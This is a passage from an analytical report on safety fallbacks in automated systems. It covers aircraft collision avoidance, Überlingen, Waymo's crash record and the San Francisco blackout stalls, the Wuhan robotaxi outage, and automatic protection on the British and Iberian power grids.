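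AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The same figure appeared in *Helping Pilots Avoid the Ground* seven years before the system entered service, so it cannot have come from the operating record. If the 12 saves were the only times an equipped F-16 needed the system, they would show, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 78%, by the calculation used for the train's obstacle detector. The 98% figure depends on the test flights and on how well they represent real emergencies.

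Automatic recovery and collision avoidance do not help if their data are wrong. On 6 January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared at night off the island's east coast. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* says the pilot had reported a mission computer fault that prevented him from seeing his flight path or altitude. Taiwan had not yet installed Auto GCAS on its older F-16s, and many people asked whether it would have saved him. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) thought it would not have, because Auto GCAS takes its data from the same computer. If he is right, this is a common-cause failure, which Simplex does not prevent. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller.

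The recovery manoeuvre also has to suit the aircraft. A fighter has enough thrust to climb out of almost any situation, so it needs only one manoeuvre. Transport and light aircraft climb less well but can usually turn tightly at their lower speeds, so FAA VAIL Project gives them at least three climbing manoeuvres, one straight ahead, one to the left and one to the right. An aircraft in a narrow valley may be unable to climb over the ridge ahead but able to turn away from it. The recoverable set then includes every state from which at least one manoeuvre works, and the checker must act before the last usable one stops working.

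### An aircraft that lands itself

Pulling up is enough only if the pilot can then fly the aircraft. If nobody on board can fly the aircraft, Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, chooses an airport, contacts air traffic control, flies there and lands.

Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado, which triggered the system automatically. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but according to *Flying* they chose to monitor the system rather than disengage it because flying conditions were difficult. The aircraft landed safely near Denver. *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes Garmin confirming the activation and landing. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (ABC News, 2025)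 reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, also said the system had activated after the pilot lost contact with controllers.

About 1,700 aircraft carry Autoland, according to RTTNews, so one landing is almost no evidence of how often it would fail. Most of the evidence for its reliability has to come from certification work and tests. The flight does show how much the fallback relies on other people. Autoland's automated radio messages wrongly reported pilot incapacitation, and controllers had to keep other traffic away from an aircraft that would not follow instructions. Controllers can manage this for one aircraft in an emergency, but it would be much harder if a single fault sent twenty to the same airport.

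### Standards and proposed rules

ASTM International, a standards body, has turned the Simplex idea into an aviation standard, F3269. The first edition, in 2017, covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft generally. The standard describes a complex function surrounded by a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch. Developers must assure the surrounding parts to the level appropriate to the hazard, which lets them use a complex function that they could not certify on its own.

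The European Union Aviation Safety Agency focuses more on the learned component. In November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, under which developers would provide evidence on matters such as data, training and explanations. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The run-time approach is therefore more useful to a developer who wants a learned model to fly without human approval of each action, provided that engineers can define a recoverable set.

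### Avoiding a collision with another aircraft

Unlike the ground, which is fixed and can be mapped in advance, another aircraft may be manoeuvring at the same moment to avoid the same collision. AFRL has developed a combined system to prevent both ground and mid-air collisions, and says that the algorithms passed flight tests in 2017. The system was held back by the lack of a suitable data link through which fighters could exchange their positions and speeds.

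Most airliners carry TCAS II, a decades-old collision avoidance system that exchanges messages with nearby aircraft through their transponders. If two aircraft are on course to come too close, each system selects a vertical manoeuvre and sends its chosen direction to the other. If one crew is instructed to climb, the other system must select a manoeuvre that keeps its aircraft below. If both systems select the same direction simultaneously, the one on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. This rule always settles the conflict because every address is unique.

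Suppose two aircraft at the same height will cross in 25 seconds. Each crew takes five seconds to react and then climbs or descends at 8 m/s. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass 320 metres apart. If only one manoeuvres, they pass 160 metres apart. If both descend, they are still at the same height when they meet.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, uses a table that engineers calculate in advance. Each entry describes an encounter by the height difference, both vertical speeds, the time left before the aircraft meet and the advice already in force, and gives an expected penalty for each possible piece of advice. The designers set a very high penalty for a collision and much lower ones for disturbing a crew or reversing earlier advice.

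The calculation runs backwards from the moment at which the aircraft meet. With t seconds left, the lowest expected cost J of a state s is

J(t, s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(t − 1, s′) ],

where a is the advice, c its immediate cost and P the probability that state s′ follows a second later. At t = 0, the cost is that of a collision if the aircraft are too close, and otherwise zero. Invented numbers show the effect. Let a collision cost 1,000 and an alert cost 1. If the collision risk without an alert is 0.05%, saying nothing costs 0.5, so the system stays silent. If the risk is 1% and an alert would reduce it to 0.1%, saying nothing costs 10 and alerting costs 2, so the system alerts.

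In flight, the system allows for uncertain measurements by assigning probabilities to several possible states. For each advisory, it averages the penalties in the table over those states, weighted by probability, and selects the advisory with the lowest average penalty. It therefore requires a realistic estimate of its measurement error rather than an exact position.

Developers tested the table on very large numbers of encounters simulated from models of recorded air traffic. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory proved mathematically when a given piece of advice is safe, under stated assumptions about how both aircraft move. They checked the table as it then stood and found cases in which its advice did not meet these conditions. Optimisation had not ruled these cases out, because a table that performs best on average can still contain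 unsafe entries.

On most airliners, the pilots fly the advised manoeuvre by hand. On the A380, Airbus introduced an autopilot mode that flies it for them, and later offered the mode on other models, including the A350 and the A320 family. ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for large drones, also allows an automatic response. In the example above, each aircraft lost 40 metres of separation because its crew took time to react. Automation removes most of that delay.

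### Überlingen: a human instruction against an automatic one

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS II. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while technicians serviced part of his equipment. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

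Seconds later, the two collision avoidance systems issued coordinated advice for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed it. The Tupolev's crew now had contradictory instructions, and they continued to descend when the controller, whose screen did not show the automatic advice, repeated his instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

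Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller's instruction would have taken the Tupolev below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, and the automatic plan would have separated them if the Tupolev had climbed. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed the automatic plan. The human override was dangerous because the controller did not know what the Boeing was about to do.

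German investigators also faulted the rules for not stating clearly enough which instruction took priority. The same conflict had nearly caused a collision seventeen months before Überlingen, when one Japan Airlines crew followed a controller and another followed TCAS. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow the automatic advice even if a controller contradicts it, and that controllers must not try to change the flight path of a crew that has reported such advice. Engineers also improved the logic that reverses the advice when the other aircraft does not comply.

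The remedy therefore gave people less authority in the last seconds before a possible collision. It works because every airline and air traffic controller must follow the same rule. Several controllers acting on one power grid would need an equally clear rule for which one gives way.

The protocol does not cover every situation. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, and close to the ground it stops issuing instructions to climb or descend, partly because a descent there could be fatal. In January 2025, an airliner on approach to Washington and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet, killing 67 people. Both aircraft were flying on routes that the authorities had approved. The airliner's system had issued a traffic warning, but it could not recommend a manoeuvre at that height.

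## Driverless cars: safety argued from the operating record

A driverless car shares the road with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who need no permission to move. No interlocking can keep these road users and the car apart, so developers depend more than railways or aircraft makers do on evidence of how their vehicles have performed. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi business, has the most published evidence.

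### What the safety case has to cover

In 2020 the American safety organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists what the case must cover, including machine learning, data links, maintenance and how the vehicle deals with passengers and other road users. It does not prescribe a design, a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. The developer must deal with each hazard on the lists or explain why it does not apply. The lists help with the completeness problem in the feeder example because they include things that other people have missed, but they cannot prove that nothing is missing. An assessor independent of the developers then reviews the case.

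UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds once the vehicle is in service. Suppose a safety case depends on a remote assistant answering a car's request for help within ten seconds. An indicator would track response times, and slow responses would count against the case even if no car had crashed.

On its safety data page, Waymo describes a three-part process. The company tests each new configuration of hardware and software before release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving and the operation of the service. It separately uses a safety case to examine whether this process is adequate to show that there is no unreasonable risk. It then uses crash data to check the earlier judgment. Waymo says the crash data do not define what is safe enough. Outsiders can examine these data more easily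 than the other parts of the process.

### The crash record to March 2026

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts every qualifying crash, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
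| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.06 | 1.11 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |

The benchmark comes from police crash reports and official mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on all roads except freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported, Waymo raises the benchmark for reported injuries. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%.

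The comparison with human drivers cannot account for every difference. Late-night driving is more dangerous, but the mileage data are annual averages that do not show the time of day. Some Waymo cars travel with nobody inside to injure, although airbag deployments were lower by about as much as injuries were. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering more than 25 million miles, partly addressed this by comparing Waymo with newer cars, and still found 90% fewer injury claims. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), another limit is that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

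Waymo gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with exact methods for counts. The intervals matter most for serious crashes, because there have been so few. A 94% reduction that amounts to 47 fewer crashes implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had fifty. The exact interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even the upper limit, 0.04 crashes per million miles, is about 83% below the benchmark, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

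The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 340 expected from the benchmark. It had 73 in which one vehicle hit another from behind, compared with an expected 139.

Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, most recently with results for 56.7 million miles. Waymo itself applied the method to the larger total, and it publishes the crash identifiers and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. Waymo also supplies the crash reports, under a federal order that lets the regulator investigate inconsistencies. In its June summary, Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transport research institute, who says the consistency across locations supports the conclusions, though hers is an informed opinion and not an audit.

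### The rule of three

The table has no separate row for deaths because, according to Waymo, its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

The distance needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

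(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. (It also gives the roughly 300 obstacle encounters that the driverless train needed for its 1% target.)

About 1.1 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, its developer needs 3/(1.1 × 10⁻⁸), or roughly 270 million, miles without a death. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026, and its total would have reached that distance around the end of that month.

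The distance driven is, on its own, weak evidence of safety. If the record includes one fatal crash, whoever caused it, the distance needed to show a death rate below the human rate rises to about 430 million miles. Showing a death rate ten times lower than the human rate takes about 2.7 billion miles without a death.

The national figure is also only a rough comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes. In Waymo's example of why units matter, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the first figure would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

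For now, Waymo relies partly on simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but they cannot show whether the software would cause new kinds.

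### Updates, new cities and shared causes

The rule of three assumes that the same system drove every mile. Waymo combines the records of all its versions, arguing that separating them would leave too few miles for each and that studies of automatic braking also combine several manufacturers. This is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but less so for judging whether the latest update is safe. At 4 million miles a week, a version used for a month drives about 17 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper bound on its death rate is about 17 per 100 million miles, or about 16 times the human rate.

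New cities raise a similar problem. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, because it had none in 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a 30% chance (e^(−1.2)) of having none. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's serious crash rate there is 0.56 per million miles, more than twice the human benchmark. The Los Angeles result is much stronger, since Waymo also had no serious crashes there and human drivers would have had nearly eight. In August 2026, when Waymo was deploying cars to 15 American cities, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept meeting situations they had no script for.

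The assumption of independence may be the weakest. Cars that run the same software share its mistakes, and a storm or power cut can put the whole fleet into the same unusual situation at once. If 800 cars drive through a blackout, the record gains thousands of miles but only one blackout. (Blackouts themselves are harder still to assess this way, because large ones are so rare.)

Conservative Bayesian methods deal with part of this. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a full probability distribution over possible crash rates, which no assessor can honestly supply. Bev Littlewood, Robin Bloomfield and others at City, University of London developed an alternative in which the assessor states only a limited belief, and the calculation assumes the most pessimistic distribution that fits it. Suppose the assessor is confident to degree θ, before launch, that the rate is at most ε, and wants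 to know whether it is at most some higher limit b. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that it is at most b is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn)].

The pessimistic distribution puts all the favourable belief at ε and all the rest just above b, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. If b is the human death rate, ε is half of it, and the fleet drives 270 million miles without a death, an assessor who began 80% confident ends at about 95%, while one who began 50% confident ends at only 82%. The work done before launch therefore still matters after hundreds of millions of miles, because it determines the assessor's starting confidence.

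After an update, the assessor must also judge how likely the new version is to be no worse than the old one. If the assessor is 95% confident in the old version and 90% confident that the update did no harm, confidence in the new version may be as low as 85%. This is a sensible way to reuse evidence from the old version while allowing for the risk that the update did harm. It does not help with the blackout, because the formula still assumes that the miles are independent.

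### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that the cars met no notable problems for the first few hours after noon. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

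Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, which Waymo says included some for ordinary traffic and other causes. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. (It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this looks like a count of stops rather than cars.)

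The city describes more serious consequences than Waymo does. The Transportation Authority reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cars that emergency workers had to move, and says it cannot speculate about the workers' wider experience. Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026.

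Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but it would not tell the city how many it had for each car. Such a system can fail suddenly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes, and the assistants can together answer 40 requests a minute. If the cars request confirmation at one signal in ten, they send 16 requests a minute and hardly wait. If they request it at one in three, they send about 53 a minute, and a queue forms. The queue grows until 200 cars are standing still and each request takes five minutes. It stops growing then because the other 600 cars send only 40 requests a minute, which the assistants can answer. In reality the delays would probably get worse, because the stationary cars would hold up traffic and create more situations in which other cars need help.

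### Safe for one car, harmful for a fleet

A single car can reasonably wait at a confusing intersection, because waiting avoids a collision with cross traffic and the drivers behind can usually go round. When hundreds of cars wait like this on the same streets, they block buses, fire engines and one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and pointed out that someone might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

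Even if every car can always stop safely, the fleet as a whole may therefore not be able to. The crash statistics do not show this problem because they include crashes in which another vehicle runs into a stationary Waymo, but omit delays such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

The power cut also shows a weakness of per-action approval. Remote confirmation works as a safeguard when one car needs help and a person is free to give it. In a blackout, the event that makes the cars need help also overloads the people who provide it, which is a common-cause failure. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*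 (2026), he argued that regulators should now demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for backup remote operations. More assistants would help, but a company that employs enough of them for a rare emergency will have most of them idle the rest of the time.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests from its cars. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark signals with fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. In effect, the company replaced some individual approvals with one approval for a whole area. This removes much of the queue, but a wrongly marked region would affect every car in it, so the safety case needs a claim about the marking.

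It is less clear who outside the company judges the risk from the whole fleet. When Waymo applied to expand in California, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the power cut. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo for its procedures for major disruptions and approved the expansion in August. Staff ruled the agency's objection outside the scope of their review and said the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for safe operation on public roads.

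### A second fleet stops in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China. Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries.

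Baidu gave no immediate explanation. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reported that a customer service representative claimed to know nothing of a widespread malfunction. Baidu had still not commented on the cause when The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had suspended new permits nationwide and Baidu's service in Wuhan. In November, Gasgoo (2026) reported that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, claimed Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers. Even if he is right about crashes, that record does not address outages like the one that stranded passengers in Wuhan.

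A commentary published by iFeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping where they were. It also says several vehicles hit the stationary cars from behind. No official account has confirmed the cause. If the commentary is right, a single lost connection triggered the fallback in every car, and the fallback worked as designed.

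The same commentary reports that a draft Chinese national standard would require a car to rely on its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would prevent the worst kind of stop, in a live traffic lane, provided that the car can reach the roadside unaided. The developer would then have to show that the car can do so safely without human help, even when every other car in the fleet is also trying to pull over.

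## Automatic grid protection with settings approved in advance

Power grids have long used automatic devices that act alone. When lightning strikes a line, its circuit breakers open without an operator's approval. Engineers choose the settings beforehand, and each device acts when its measurements reach them. The controllers follow fixed rules that people can read in full, so this is about the simplest form of bounded autonomy. Even so, devices that worked as approved contributed to major power cuts in Britain in 2019 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

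### Relays, load shedding and remedial action schemes

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line or machine and opens a circuit breaker when they indicate a fault. If a tree touches a high-voltage line, the relay typically detects the fault within a few hundredths of a second, and the breaker interrupts the current about a tenth of a second after the fault began, before an operator could read the alarm. A much longer fault could damage equipment or push nearby generators out of step with the rest of the grid.

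Relays also back one another up, so their settings depend on each other. Suppose relay A is at the start of a line and relay B protects the far half. Both detect a fault in the far half, so engineers make A wait 0.3 seconds longer than B. B then clears the fault alone, and customers on the near half keep their supply. If B fails, A disconnects the whole line. If someone later adds half a second to B's delay for a good local reason, A will trip first.

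Automatic under-frequency load shedding disconnects blocks of customers when frequency falls to set values, so that demand comes back into line with generation. Immediately after a loss of generation, frequency falls at a rate of

df/dt = f₀ΔP / (2E),

where f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP the lost power and E the energy stored in the grid's rotating machines (its inertia). With E at 200,000 megawatt-seconds, a loss of 1,500 MW makes a 50 Hz grid fall by about 0.19 Hz per second. If nothing else responded, it would reach 48.8 Hz, where British load shedding starts, in a little over six seconds. Reserves normally slow the fall, but an operator would still have very little time to decide which towns to cut off.

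A remedial action scheme automatically takes predetermined actions, such as tripping generation, when defined conditions occur. Suppose a power plant supplies a city over two lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW. N-1 security limits the plant to sending 1,000 MW, because one line must be able to carry all the power if the other opens. If a scheme cuts the plant's output by 500 MW as soon as either line opens, the plant can send 1,500 MW. A person could sometimes make this cut instead, because an overloaded line may take minutes to overheat, but a generator that is losing synchronism with the grid leaves well under a second to act.

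The grid also depends on the scheme, because on an ordinary afternoon the two lines carry 500 MW more than would be safe without it.

### PRC-012-2 as a safety argument

In North America, such a scheme needs approval under PRC-012-2, a standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The US energy regulator, FERC, approved the standard in 2017. According to Henneberg and Erwin in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, FERC had earlier ruled similar proposals unenforceable, partly because they were "fill in the blank" standards, its term for standards that left regional organisations to write the criteria later.

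The standard in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) works much like a safety case. Before a new scheme enters service, its owner must document the conditions the scheme responds to, the actions it takes and the studies behind it. The reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid over a wide area, has four months to review these documents, unless the two agree on another schedule. The scheme cannot operate until the owner has resolved every reliability problem the coordinator finds. NERC gave this task to reliability coordinators because they know more about neighbouring areas than owners do and are less likely to have a commercial interest in the result.

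The owner must then show that the grid can tolerate two kinds of error. If one component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for that event. If one component malfunctions and triggers the scheme by mistake, the grid must remain stable, avoid a cascade, and keep its equipment and voltages within limits. In the example, the city must be able to withstand a mistaken loss of 500 MW of supply.

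Protecting against one of these errors tends to make the other more likely, as with the driverless train's obstacle detectors. If each channel fails independently once in 100 demands, two channels that can each cut the plant's output will both fail once in 10,000 demands, but they will cause twice as many false trips as one channel. With three channels, two of which must agree, the scheme fails about three times in 10,000 demands, and a false trip requires two errors at once.

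The coordinator also checks that the scheme does not interact badly with other schemes or with protection and control systems. Few of the safety arguments from transport include an equivalent claim. A planning coordinator repeats the interaction check and the analysis of both kinds of error at least once every five years. A draft of the standard, NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2015), explains that changes to the network or its operating conditions can alter a scheme's effect on the grid. Owners must also test most schemes every six years and analyse each operation, or failure to operate, within 120 days.

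The standard sets no tolerable failure rate, unlike the railway standards. It requires the grid to survive the failure of one component, regardless of how likely that failure is. This requirement is easier to check than a failure rate, but it leaves out some common-cause failures. For example, if an engineer enters the same wrong setting in both channels, the scheme fails even though every component works.

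A scheme does not need to pass the single-component tests if the coordinator designates it as "limited impact", which the coordinator can do if neither its failure nor its unwanted operation could cause or contribute to a cascade or to instability. NERC's examples include a scheme that disconnects generation to protect equipment from high voltage. The designation is reasonable for one such scheme, but in Spain many separate devices disconnected generation for that reason within seconds of one another.

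A protection misoperation is a trip without cause, a trip that comes too slowly or a failure to trip. In recent years, misoperations have made up several per cent of all protection operations in North America. That rate would be alarming for an interlocking, but a grid can usually tolerate it because most misoperations are unnecessary trips, and an N-1 secure grid can withstand the loss of any one line. The rate also gives little indication of how many bad settings have not yet caused trouble. A relay that trips exactly where its owner intended is normally counted as operating correctly, even if the grid badly needed the generator it disconnected.

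### Britain, 9 August 2019

Shortly before 5 pm, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's protection worked as intended. It cleared the fault in about a tenth of a second, and the line was soon back in service.

Two large power stations then lost output almost at once. Output from the Hornsea offshore wind farm fell by 737 MW because its control system became unstable after the brief dip in voltage. A steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant tripped, removing another 244 MW. Both should have kept running through an ordinary lightning fault. Their combined loss of 981 MW was still just within the grid's reserve of about 1,000 MW.

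The grid lost roughly 500 MW more from small generators. These had relays to detect islanding, in which a fault cuts off a local generator and nearby homes from the grid, and the generator keeps the wires live while repair crews believe they are dead. The relays were set to detect two signs of islanding, a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave and a rapid change in frequency. Both signs appeared that afternoon although there was no island, so the relays, following their approved settings, disconnected healthy generators from a grid that was short of power.

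Frequency stopped falling at about 49.1 Hz, but another turbine at Little Barford then tripped and frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. Load shedding cut about 5% of demand, and frequency recovered within minutes. This controlled cut probably prevented a much larger one. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, says the event disconnected more than a million customers for nearly an hour.

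The electronics on some commuter trains around London shut down that evening when the supply frequency fell below 49 Hz. Drivers could restart some of the trains, but others stayed locked until a technician arrived with a laptop, because recent software had made the shutdown permanent when it should have been temporary. Passengers waited for hours after the grid had recovered. A stopped train is safe in the narrow sense, but the railway had no quick way to restart many of them at once. Waymo had a similar problem with its cars in San Francisco.

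The settings on many islanding relays became outdated as the grid changed. These relays tripped if frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz per second. By the formula above, losing 1,000 MW on a grid with 300,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy makes frequency fall at 0.083 Hz per second, which is too slow to trip the relays. If wind and solar farms replace enough rotating machines to halve the stored energy, the same loss makes frequency fall at 0.167 Hz per second and the relays trip, even though their settings have not changed and their test certificates are still valid. Britain has since paid thousands of generator owners to change these settings.

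### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout involved high voltage rather than a simple shortage of generation, and one rule for renewable plants contributed a good deal to it. Most of these plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the active power they produced. Suppose a solar farm produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 Mvar of reactive power. If the market price falls and the farm cuts production to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar, which raises the voltage just as the lines are becoming more lightly loaded. Inverters can instead adjust reactive power in response to voltage. According to EPRI (2025), the American electricity industry's research institute, Spain had required this capability for many years but did not use it. UKERC notes that the Spanish operator had identified the shortfall and was waiting for the regulator to approve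 new rules.

At 12:32, voltage began to rise at many points on the network. Large renewable plants had reduced their output by about 500 MW, POWER reports, and so absorbed less reactive power. The briefing for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the next steps:

- At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 MW of wind and solar generation.
- At 12:33:16, 727 MW of solar generation near Badajoz disconnected.
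- Over the next two seconds, another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces.
- At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened.

Voltage rose further with each group of disconnections, and more plants tripped. The three groups disconnected over about 21 seconds, too quickly for anyone to approve or refuse each trip, and removed 2,010 MW. POWER reports that some plants tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief voltage spike pass.

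Many renewable plants connect to the main grid through collector substations owned by other companies. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), when voltage on the 400 kV grid changed quickly, the 220 kV equipment behind these substations exceeded its own voltage limit, and protection then disconnected the plants. The 400 kV grid's voltage alone therefore does not show whether the plants will stay connected. Enlit reports that ENTSO-E's analysis also found the system was sensitive to protection that measured voltage away from a plant's grid connection point.

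The expert panel's findings make it possible to separate equipment that followed the rules from equipment that did not:

| Equipment | What it did | Did it follow the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants at a fixed power factor | Absorbed less reactive power as their output fell | Yes |
| Overvoltage protection at some plants | Tripped below the required voltage, or with no delay | No |
| Some large conventional generators | Provided the required reactive power less than 75% of the time | No, unless they had an exemption |
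| Rooftop solar inverters | Tripped as voltage rose, out of the operators' sight | Largely unknown |
| Automatic load shedding | Disconnected pumps and customers as frequency fell | Yes |

ENTSO-E says many protection settings at the time of the blackout diverged from the requirements or did not match the system's needs, but even correct settings would have left very little margin. POWER explains that Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV in some conditions, while a separate rule required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. At 435 kV, the grid could therefore be within its limit while older plants were allowed to disconnect.

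Load shedding, which disconnects customers, could not help much because it was designed to correct a shortage of generation, not high voltage. When voltage is already high, disconnecting customers can raise it further, because lines with less load produce more reactive power. EPRI's review makes the same point. Two large Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, so its criticism of the grid operator should be read with some caution, but this physical effect is undisputed. The panel confirmed that the load shedding met the applicable requirements. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, made the same claim about the transmission grid but said it lacked enough information to judge the distribution companies.

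Voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to the extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Europe's incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so a monitor based on that definition would have reported no violation in Spain before the blackout.

Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but Spanish operators had to connect and disconnect them by hand. They had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when voltage was low during the oscillations. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators did not have time to connect the rest. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, and warned that rapid switching can outpace tools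 that recalculate the state of the grid only every five or ten minutes. Per-action approval did not make the grid safer here, and the panel recommended automatic control of the reactors.

Automatic reactors would have needed settings too, and these could also have been wrong. If thirty reactors all connected at the same voltage, they might lower the voltage too far and then all disconnect. Engineers usually stagger the thresholds and delays to prevent this, so the right setting for one device again depends on the settings of the others.

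### Right for each device, wrong for the grid

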